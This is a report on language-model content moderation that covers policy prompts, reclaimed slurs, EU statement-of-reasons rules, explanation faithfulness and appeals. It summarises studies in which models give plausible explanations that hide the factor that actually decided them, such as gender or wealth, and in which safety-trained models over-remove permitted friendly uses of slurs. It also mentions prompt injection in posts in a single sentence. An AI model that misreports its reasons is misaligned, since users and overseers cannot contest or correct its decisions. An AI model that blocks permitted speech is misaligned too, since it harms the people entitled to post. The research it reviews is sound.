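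Training also shapes what a model treats as harmful. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,000 posts with four sets of rules, for settings such as esports chat and shopping reviews. Each set allowed everything it did not expressly forbid. The models often failed to update their decisions when the rules changed, especially when the new rules permitted something that safety training discourages. A rule that allows friendly uses of a slur is one example. A committee of three AI models supplied most of the answers counted as correct, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed, so the benchmark may share some of the bias it is meant to detect.

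A language model can rely on a label's usual meaning instead of the definition it was given. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". GPT-4's agreement with the original labels fell from 0.42 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement. A model that fully followed the swapped definitions would have scored around zero or lower. A platform that gives "hate speech" an unusual meaning should therefore check that the model uses that meaning, or choose a name with fewer associations.

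Two models can also interpret the same prompt differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. Each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied to any post in the sample, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored them. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged these cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

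The model also receives instructions from sources other than the platform. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's, and the platform's over the user's. The developer's instructions may therefore override a platform's rule if the two conflict. Someone can also hide instructions to the model inside a post, a trick known as prompt injection.

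### Effects on the people who make the rules

Neumann and colleagues worry most about how policy prompts affect governance. On a centrally run platform, policy specialists used to test a rule with moderators and outside experts, and those discussions shaped how people understood it. With a policy prompt, all of that understanding has to be written into one text for a machine.

In communities run by volunteers, members may still debate and write the rules, but they get less practice in applying them and lose expertise. Those who write the prompt may keep it secret to make evasion harder, so other members can't see the rule. They may also reword a rule because the model misapplies it, and the community's norms then gradually shift towards rules the model can apply. Palla and colleagues add that many platforms could end up with similar, simpler rules for the same reason.

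These effects are plausible, but Neumann and colleagues argue for them without data from communities that have made the change. They conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions. That is workable for a small forum but much harder for a platform where software already decides most cases. Both can adopt a more modest proposal from Palla and colleagues, a "prompt genealogy" that records every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Volunteers could publish this record and vote on prompt changes as they do on rule changes.

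### Whether decisions follow the stated criterion

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, kept the posts fixed and changed the criterion. They used three:

- Appearance: the post is unsafe if explicit or severe language dominates it, but not if such language is mild or incidental.
- Intention: the post is unsafe if the author personally endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
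- Demonstration: the post is unsafe if it gives practical instructions or details that someone could copy.

A person who asks how to commit a murder and escape punishment expresses a harmful intention but provides no instructions. That request is therefore unsafe under the second criterion and safe under the third. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models tested, classified it as unsafe under both.

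The researchers drew posts from four public datasets and asked each model about each criterion in a separate query. They then scored the models on posts where two criteria required different answers, counting a model as correct only if it got both right. A model that ignored the criterion would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 25% on average. The table gives results for the two strongest models, GPT-5.2 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second.

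| Dataset | Appearance and intention | Appearance and demonstration | Intention and demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 74%, 72% | 80%, 81% | 29%, 25% |
| X-Sensitive | 78%, 75% | 81%, 84% | 39%, 34% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41%, 54% | 86%, 62% | 53%, 47% |
| ToxicChat | 55%, 56% | 58%, 50% | 17%, 7% |

Decisions changed with the criterion, but unreliably. Both models usually separated offensive wording from instructions but were much worse at separating a harmful intention from instructions, even though their accuracy on the datasets' original labels was between 76% and 91%. Under the appearance criterion, all four models also flagged many posts whose language was only mild or incidental. A model that does this is likely to remove the joke regardless of any instructions in the prompt about friendly use.

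To produce the labels that this test treats as correct, GPT-4.1 rated each post on six features, such as offensive wording and the author's support for what the post describes, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into labels. On a check of 200 posts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with these labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 100%, but label errors can hardly explain scores of 7% or 17%. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, so a platform should reuse the method and not assume that the scores still hold.

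### Community members and the "IYKYK" audit

Reclaimed slurs are harder to test because members of the targeted group disagree about them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay men, the b-word for women and the n-word for Black people. They recruited 21 annotators through Queer in AI, Women in ML and Black in AI, all networks of AI researchers. Nine people labelled the b-word posts and six labelled each of the other sets. Each annotator belonged to the community targeted by the slur in the posts they labelled.

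The annotators said whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. The researchers compared the answers with the "identity attack" score from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool that is now being retired. They calculated the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a post, *h*, and Perspective's score for it, *s*, as (1/*n*) Σ |*h* − *s*|, where *n* is the number of posts and 0 means a perfect match.

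| Slur | Agreement (alpha), author in group | Agreement (alpha), author outside | Gap to Perspective, author in group | Gap to Perspective, author outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Agreement was low even on whether a use was derogatory, where it was highest (alpha of 0.19 to 0.33). All annotators agreed on whether the slur was reclaimed, and in which sense, for only 3–7% of posts. The one negative alpha may be misleading. Alpha can fall to zero or below when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and most annotators may have wanted to report outsiders who use the n-word.

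Perspective's scores for the n-word were close to what the annotators wanted for outsiders and far from what they wanted for Black authors. In effect, the tool treated every author as an outsider, and no post with the word scored below 0.40. Some of the largest errors for the other slurs were basic misreadings. One post used the British slang word for cigarettes in a remark about smoking twenty at once. Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it from a gay author.

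Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why members of one group disagree. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Others said their view of a word changed after they learned its history or moved to a new community.

The study had only six annotators, so one person's change of mind would move the reported share by 17 percentage points. They were also AI researchers, who are an unusual part of any community, and they saw the posts without the profiles or conversations that real readers often have. The study is still good evidence that hiring annotators from the group concerned doesn't produce a single correct answer. Chance and colleagues reject the obvious technical remedy, predicting each author's identity, because it would support surveillance.

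### General models and models built for moderation

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test language models. They took the annotators' majority view as correct, which made about 59% of the posts reclaimed and the rest derogatory. They compared four general models, each with a related system built for moderation. The table shows which of each pair had the higher F1 at finding reclaimed uses, and how adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt affected the results.

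| General model | Moderation model | Higher F1 | Effect of adding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o, slightly | Both improved |
| Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma | Both improved |
| Llama 3 | LlamaGuard 3 | LlamaGuard 3, by 0.01 | Llama 3 got worse; LlamaGuard 3 could not be steered |
| WildChat | WildGuard | WildChat | WildChat got worse; WildGuard could not be steered |

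Neither type was consistently better. Agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and had an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 37%. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the added definitions, beat the 59% accuracy of labeling every post as reclaimed.

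The definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for the models that improved. Some of that gain came from the models becoming more lenient. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Calling every post reclaimed would have produced an F1 of about 0.74, so a rise to 0.64 is weak evidence that the model could tell the two uses apart.

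Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' reasons more than their decisions. Without definitions, the reasons referred to features of the post, such as emojis, hashtags and affectionate phrasing. With definitions, they repeated the prompt's vocabulary, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a use was derogatory. Different models also gave very similar reasons even when their decisions differed. A reason that repeats the wording of the policy, including one shown to users, is therefore poor evidence that the policy produced the decision.

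A flaw in the experiment makes it hard to judge how much the definitions helped. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. The longer prompt told the models to assume this too, but the basic prompt did not, so some of the improvement with the longer prompt may come from that assumption. Including it in both prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

Most of the models date from 2024, and WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Newer evidence from Majumdar and colleagues favours general models. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the posts and scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general counterpart. A model sold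 for safety may therefore not follow a platform's rules better than a general one. A platform should first check whether the model can take a written policy at all, since Chance and Chang had no way to correct the failures they found in LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard.

### A test that a team can run

These studies suggest a test that a small team can build in a few weeks. The team first writes down the decision the rule requires for each post, then runs four checks.

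1. **A relevant fact changes.** The team writes two versions of a post that differ in one fact that matters under the rule. In one, the author uses the slur about himself and his friends, and in the other about a stranger who has just annoyed him. The first should stay up and the second should come down. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows why this check is needed: small rewordings that changed the moral meaning of a scenario changed people's ratings but barely affected those of some older models.
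2. **An irrelevant fact changes.** The joke is about a night out in Leeds in one version and in Bristol in the other. The decision should stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), 27.3% of verdicts on personal disputes flipped when the researchers retold the story in the third person. The team has to choose these changes with care, because a third-person version of the joke would no longer be self-description.
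3. **The rule changes and the posts don't.** The team replaces "no slurs that attack a person or group" with "no slurs". Friendly uses should now come down, while attacks should come down under both rules. It should also make the change in the other direction, because Dong and colleagues found that models have particular trouble with more permissive rules.
4. **The team splits the results by group and language.** People who speak each language should write the posts themselves, since a word that speakers have reclaimed in one language may have no friendly use in another.

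Each version needs its own query so that the model can't compare the two. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in simulated court cases, uses this method. The team should also run identical posts several times to learn how often decisions change by chance.

The first two checks only work together. A model that removes everything never changes its decision over an irrelevant fact, so it scores 100% on the second check and 0% on the first. The following results are invented, with 100 pairs or posts in each cell:

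| Invented results | Relevant fact: both decisions right | Irrelevant fact: decision unchanged | Changed rule: friendly post kept, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, slur for gay men | 84 | 96 | 78 |
| English, slur for Black people | 52 | 95 | 41 |
| Arabic, slur for gay men | 55 | 71 | 50 |
| Average | 64 | 87 | 56 |

The averages describe none of the three rows well. The model mostly applies the rule to the English slur for gay men. It is just as consistent with the slur for Black people, but often wrong. If it removed both posts in 44 of the 48 failed pairs, it is probably reacting to the word and ignoring who is speaking to whom. The team could add examples of friendly use to the prompt and repeat the test.

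In the Arabic row, the model has almost the same score on relevant facts but a different problem. It changes its decision in 29 of 100 pairs when nothing important has changed, so some of its 55 successes may be luck. New examples may not help if the model is weak in Arabic. The platform should send these posts to people who speak the dialect until it has a better model for Arabic. With 100 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the difference between 52 and 84 is real, but the 3 points between 52 and 55 could be chance.

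The team should set some pairs aside while it rewrites the prompt, because a prompt tuned to pass particular examples may fail on new ones. It should also rerun the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

Some posts have no agreed answer, such as when the rule doesn't settle the case and gay annotators split 60–40 on it. The team can leave these posts out of the score and instead check that the model answers "review".

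The paired posts also state facts about the author that real posts often omit. A model can pass every check and still remove the joke when the post doesn't say that its author is gay. The team can test for this by adding a third version of each post that says nothing about the author. If the model removes that version as often as the hostile stranger's version, it is treating unknown authors as outsiders, as Perspective did with the n-word.

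## Explaining a removal to the person affected

If a model removes the joke because nothing in the post shows that its author is gay, the author can correct the mistake only if he learns the reason. An explanation should let him understand what happened, comply with the rule next time if he chooses to, and object if he thinks the decision was wrong. To comply, he needs to know what to write differently, but to object he needs to know the rule, the facts the platform relied on and how it applied the rule to those facts.

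*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from giving reasons why it is acceptable. The person who posted the joke needs both. A hate speech score of 0.78 and a threshold of 0.7 explain how the platform decided to remove it, but give him no reason to accept the removal. If the platform tells him only that it wants to protect gay readers, he has a reason but doesn't know how the platform applied it to his post.

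### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act sets minimum contents for the notice. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, Article 17 obliges hosting services to send "a clear and specific statement of reasons" to users when they remove, hide or demote a post, stop payments for it or suspend an account. The duty applies whether the post is illegal or only breaks the platform's own terms. The statement must contain at least:

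- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post;
- any use of automated means in making the decision, including whether software detected the post;
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the post falls under it;
- how the user can seek redress from the platform, an out-of-court body or a court.

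A notice should cover both how the post was detected and how the decision to remove it was made, because these are separate steps. Software may find a post and a person may then decide to remove it, or a reader may report it and software may decide. The notice does not have to include the score, the threshold or the name of the model.

The duty does not apply if the platform has no contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam). Otherwise the statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must let the user make effective use of the available redress. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the Act gives no benchmark for this standard, so platforms decide how much detail is enough.

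### How specific the statements are

Online platforms must also submit their statements to the European Commission's public database. The database leaves out personal data and the posts themselves, so researchers can judge how specific a statement is but not whether it is right.

Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Twitch. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. All 25 identified the platform and the restriction, and disclosed whether software had made the decision. But 18 contained no free text on why the item fell under the rule. Most of these repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. Under a stricter reading, which did not count a label such as "Photo Quality Issue" as a reason, the number rose to 24. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French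 for "empty". The only statement that passed both readings concerned a browser extension, which the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use.

The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. The database entries may also differ from the notices that users received. For example, none of the 25 entries includes appeal instructions, but the database has no field for them.

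Larger studies have found similar problems. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. They also cite a study in which nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. They think the form causes part of the problem. A platform must choose one of seventeen categories, and some of them overlap. For the joke, "illegal or harmful speech" would fit, but so would "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", since breaking a platform's hate speech rule also breaks its terms. The database gives no rule for choosing between them.

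Disclosures about automation can be wrong too. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a platform that reported no automated actions in the database, although its own transparency reports indicated some automation. A user who relied on such a statement would think a person had read the post.

### Four kinds of explanation

A platform can explain the removal of the joke in several ways, and can combine them.

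| Kind | Example for the joke | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | "No slurs that attack a person or group" | Finding the standard | Does not show why the post breaks it |
| The marked passage | The slur, highlighted | Seeing what the software reacted to | Leaves out context |
| The smallest change | "Without this word, the post would have stayed up" | Complying | Does not defend the rule, and may teach evasion |
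| Written reasons | "The joke uses the word to mock other people" | Objecting | May not be what produced the decision |

Citing the rule takes little effort and is hard to get wrong, but the person who wrote the joke may already know the rule and think he followed it.

Software can find the passage to mark by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score falls. This works well when a single word makes the text a violation. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that the method is fundamentally limited for less explicitly toxic texts, where no single word or phrase contains the meaning. In the joke, the slur is easy to mark, but highlighting it can't show whether it is an attack, because that depends on who is speaking.

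The smallest change that would have altered the result is a form of recourse, meaning something a person can change to get a different decision next time. Software looks for the edit that changes the post least while bringing its score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and invented scores, the search might find these edits:

| Edit to the joke | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | Removed |
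| Misspell the slur by one letter | 0.41 | Kept |
| Replace the slur with "gay men" | 0.08 | Kept |
| Add "and I'm the worst of them" | 0.66 | Kept |

The misspelling is the smallest edit, but suggesting it would only show the author how to get past the filter, without explaining the rule. Replacing the slur would satisfy even a flat ban on the word, but he would lose the word he chose for himself. The added phrase supplies the fact that matters under a rule that allows friendly use. All three explanations are true of the classifier, so the platform has to choose which one to give him, and that choice depends on what it wants the rule to achieve.

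The platform can check such an edit by running the changed post through the same system, and should do so even when a language model proposes the edit to explain its own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' proposed edits changed their decisions, using open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and data such as movie reviews. The prompting method that produced the most minimal and human-like edits did not always produce the most faithful ones, so an edit can look sensible to a reader without changing the decision.

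### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a fluent paragraph for every removal, which makes written reasons practical at scale for the first time. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the decision.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

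Matton and colleagues measured this more generally by using a second model to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or swapped. The tested model then answered each version 50 times. They measured a concept's actual influence by how much the answers shifted, and its apparent influence by the share of explanations that mentioned it. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their actual influence.

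On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The margins of error overlap widely, so the ranking is uncertain. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that what the two men were doing was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but its explanations had never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which makes models cautious when a question mentions a social group.

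Moderation models could easily do the same. A model may remove the joke because it contains a slur and mentions gay men, then write that it did so because the tone is contemptuous. The author would spend his appeal arguing about the tone, which didn't affect the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models acted as observers. Each saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

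(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 25%, because errors fall from 20% to 15%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations also helped more when they came from the model that gave the answer than when they came from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This matters for platforms that let a classifier decide and then ask a language model to write the notice, because the language model has no access to the classifier's internal process.

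The same study found that 5–15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers who read them predicted wrongly. The rate was 13–15% for the smallest models and about 6–9% for the larger ones in the researchers' table. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

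The two studies are compatible, because explanations can be informative on average and still hide the decisive factor in a particular case. Each user's notice covers only one case. Neither study tested moderation decisions, so the rates they found may not apply to them.

The studies that cover moderation measure something narrower. Mothilal and colleagues asked three Llama models and one Ministral model whether posts were toxic and why, then questioned them about their reasons. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, stood by its complete list of reasons over 90% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model often declared its list sufficient and then added more reasons. All four did badly when asked about single reasons. The researchers expected a model that calls a post toxic to treat each of its reasons as enough by itself, which is too strict for contested posts. "It contains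 a slur" is not enough under a rule that allows friendly use, so a model that doesn't treat that reason as sufficient may be applying the rule correctly. The test also measures consistency, and a model can be consistent about a reason that played no part in its decision.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) shows why readers can't judge a notice's accuracy by how well it is written. Eighteen annotators rated explanations of hate speech flags in English, French and Greek. When the system had flagged a post wrongly, they rated the explanation's content lower, but the writing was still acceptably fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic the post was. A user whose joke was wrongly removed may therefore get a well-written explanation that wrongly describes it as hateful.

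*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests of faithfulness do not suit these explanations, partly because a model can answer differently each time it runs. That variation is a good reason to repeat a test, as Matton and colleagues did, rather than skip it. The paper also cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can lower its accuracy, so a platform should measure the model's error rate again after adding explanations.

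Brandes describes a principle of US administrative law under which courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies later. A platform can follow the same principle by storing the clause, the facts and the threshold when it makes a decision, and limiting the notice to what it stored. Meta removed the video from Al-Shifa Hospital partly because it had lowered its removal threshold. A notice that mentioned only the injuries on screen would have left that out.

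### Two notices for the same joke

A poor notice for the joke might read:

> Your post goes against our Community Standards on hate speech, so we removed it. We have these standards to keep everyone safe. To find out more, read our Community Standards. If you disagree with our decision, you can request a review.

The man learns which category he fell into, but not which word or clause was involved, what the platform thought he meant, or whether anyone read the post. He could get the same text for threatening a stranger. A better notice might read:

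> We removed your post of 3 May permanently and in all countries. This does not affect your account. The post uses a slur for gay men. Our rule bans slurs that attack people, but gay people may use this word about themselves. The rule balances your freedom to describe yourself in your own words against the safety of readers who know the word as a threat. We read your joke as mocking other people because nothing in the post showed that you were including yourself. If it had, we would have left the post up. Software found the post and made the decision. No person has reviewed it. If we misread the joke, you can appeal and tell us who it is about. You do not have to state your sexual orientation. You can also go to an independent dispute body or a court.

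The better notice states that removing the joke has a downside, which the poor one obscures with the phrase "keep everyone safe". It also identifies the one fact that the author knows and the platform did not. He may still lose, because he may not be able to refute the reason for the decision, but he knows what the dispute is about. The notice includes the sentence about sexual orientation because he should not have to disclose his own to appeal.

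The sentence "If it had, we would have left the post up" is a claim about how the system behaves, so the platform should test it before sending the notice. It can add a phrase that makes the self-reference clear and run the edited post through the system several times. If the system still removes the joke, the claim is false, and to be honest the platform would have to tell the author that the software removes the word no matter who uses it. That would embarrass a platform whose published rule allows friendly use, but it would give the author a much stronger objection and show staff that the system doesn't follow the rule.

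### What users do after an explanation

The best-known early evidence comes from Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert's *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), which analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed later. *Who Should Set the Standards?* reports no significant difference between explanations from a person and those from a bot. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways that help users follow the rules.

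Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from such differences, but they usually measure opinions rather than later behaviour. Gonçalves and colleagues, in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a removal with no explanation, with a link to the community guidelines or with a specific explanation. Sending people to the guidelines, as the poor notice above does, lowered their trust and their sense that the outcome was fair.

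Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, ran an online experiment with 478 people on the removal of hate speech. They varied whether AI, a person or both together made the decision, and whether it came with an explanation. Overall, it made no difference who decided. When given an explanation, participants trusted joint decisions by AI and people more than decisions by people alone, and this trust made them more willing to accept the removal. The effect was significant when the hate speech targeted Muslims but not when it targeted gay people. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that explaining a joint decision would help with a post about gay men.

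In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations sent to 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. They compared what users did next depending on whether the explanation came from a bot, a moderator's personal account or the moderation team's shared account.

They did not sort users into fixed groups but gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for three reactions. Self-censorship means a sharp drop in posting:

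*S* = 1/(1 + e^(1.443(*x* + 1.846))), where *x* = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. A user who goes from ten posts to one scores 0.66, while a user who posts as often as before still scores 0.065. Resistance, *R*, is high for users whose later posts moderators remove at an unusually high rate. Compliance is (1 − *S*)(1 − *R*), so it is high for users who keep posting and rarely have another post removed.

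Messages from bots had the best results. On average, self-censorship scores were 0.085 lower after a bot's message than after one from a team account, and 0.072 lower than after one from a personal account. Compliance scores were 0.078 and 0.045 higher, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users find a bot's decision impersonal and so take it less as a judgment on themselves. The researchers think a team account leaves users unsure whom they could appeal to.

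That interpretation is plausible, but the study is observational, and bots and people handle very different violations. The counts that Zhou and colleagues publish give these shares, leaving out explanations without a category:

| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 62% | 19% | 17% |
| Formatting or structure | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Breaking a community rule or going off its subject | 9% | 30% | 28% |
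| Low quality | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 19% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.6% | 7% | 4% |

Four-fifths of the bots' messages concerned the user's account or the format of the post. Forgetting a required tag raises no question of values, and the user can add it and continue posting. The gap between bots and human moderators persisted within each category and was wider for harmful content, so the mix of cases does not explain all of it. But cases also differ within a category. A bot may remove a post because of a banned word, while a moderator may remove one after a long quarrel and perhaps ban the user as well. The banned user's silence would then look like self-censorship in the data. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames, which will have misclassified some.

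Every user in the study received an explanation, so it can't show whether explaining is better than staying silent. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account issues. Zhou and colleagues think an elaborate message makes a serious violation feel even more serious and provokes the user. Moderators may also write longer messages to people who are already arguing with them, in which case the resistance came first.

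However, messages with more causal explanation were associated with less resistance overall. A short notice can still give the deciding fact, as in "We removed your joke because we thought it mocked other gay men, not yourself." The platform could lead with that sentence and put the legally required details below it. It could then randomly assign users the short or long version to test whether length itself causes the resistance.

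Even a reliable rise in compliance would not show that users agree with the decision. The man may stop using the word because he fears losing his account, and still believe the rule treats him unjustly. The study would count him as compliant as long as he kept posting about other things. That result is harmless for a formatting rule, but for a contested rule it may mean that the platform has silenced the speech its own exception was meant to protect.

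### Whether detailed reasons help people evade the rules

Platforms have a serious argument for keeping notices vague, which is that someone who learns exactly why a post was removed can learn how to get the next one through. For example, a harasser who knows that a misspelled slur scores only 0.41 can use that spelling to avoid removal. Zhou and colleagues note that moderation can push users towards coded language. They also think it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rule or found a way around it. Either could explain the fall in later removals that Jhaver and colleagues observed.

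The argument is strongest against publishing how the detector works, which users rarely need to know. The better notice above gives the rule, the conflict and the deciding fact, but no score, threshold or list of banned spellings. If the author then makes it clear that he is joking about himself, he is following the rule rather than evading it. A platform that uses smallest-change explanations should suggest only changes that would make the post acceptable to a person applying the rule, so it should not suggest the misspelling.

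A hostile user who reads the same notice may still pretend to be gay, since any exception that depends on who is speaking invites false claims. The platform can limit the damage by treating such a claim as a reason to review the conversation, not as proof. Withholding the reason from everyone would keep honest users from correcting a mistake, and a determined harasser could still learn what is allowed by posting variants and seeing which ones stay up.

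Spammers evade filters on a large scale and have little claim to an individual explanation, which may be why Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act exempts deceptive bulk advertising. The exemption does not cover a single joke or insult. For those posts, a platform can test how much its notices help evaders. It can randomly assign users to receive brief or detailed reasons, wait a month, and have people label a sample of each group's later posts, including posts the software left up. If detailed reasons reduce removals but the labellers find just as many violations, users have learned to avoid the filter. If violations fall too, the reasons have helped people follow the rule.

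## Giving an appeal grounds on which it can succeed

If the notice states the deciding fact, the joke's author knows what to dispute. To win his appeal, he also needs evidence for reversing the decision, which an explanation alone rarely provides.

### Recourse and contestability

Recourse, such as advice to replace the slur with "gay men", helps the author next time but assumes that the removal was right. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. If the author contests the removal, he wants the platform to restore the joke as he wrote it.

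The two aims require different information, as Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as wording, but the facts that help most in contesting a decision are often ones a person can't easily change, such as race or age. If the platform would have kept the same joke from a straight author, knowing this doesn't help the gay author avoid another removal, but it is a strong reason to question this one. The platform's interests in the two aims also differ, because it gains when users comply, while evidence of its mistakes can reduce trust in it or expose it to legal claims.

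Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Their definition covers one past decision about one person. They treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Their definition requires enough evidence to trigger a review, but not enough to overturn the decision.

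### Wrong about the post or wrong on the evidence

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the ways a decision can be wrong. They discuss loans and accusations of cheating in exams, and this report extends their framework to the joke.

Suppose the rule bans slurs that attack people. Let *y* be 1 if a post is an attack and 0 if it isn't. Let *x* be the true values of the facts the platform considers, and *x̃* the values it has on record. The true probability of an attack given those facts is *p*(*x*), the model's estimate is *p̂*(*x̃*), and the threshold is *τ*.

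| Decision | Remove the post if | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | The truth about the post |
| Epistemically correct, *d* | *p*(*x*) > *τ* | What the available evidence warrants |
| Actual, *d̂* | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* | What the platform did |

A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂* ≠ *y* and epistemically contestable if *d̂* ≠ *d*, where 1 means removal.

For example, suppose the threshold for removal is 0.7 and 100 posts, including the joke, look the same in every respect the platform considers. If 75 of them are attacks, the evidence warrants removing all 100, but removing the joke is still a mistake because it is one of the 25 harmless posts. If only 60 are attacks, the model's score of 0.78 is too high, and removing the joke is wrong both because it is harmless and because the evidence doesn't warrant it.

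Both standards come from the platform's own commitments, so the author doesn't have to persuade anyone to share his values, only hold the platform to its rule and threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this an advantage because most disputes never reach a court and depend on negotiation.

Moderation fits the framework less well than lending does. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event shows whether a joke was an attack. If informed people who accept the rule still can't agree on what counts as an attack, *y* may have no definite value, and nobody can prove the decision normatively wrong.

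### Why standard explanations fall short

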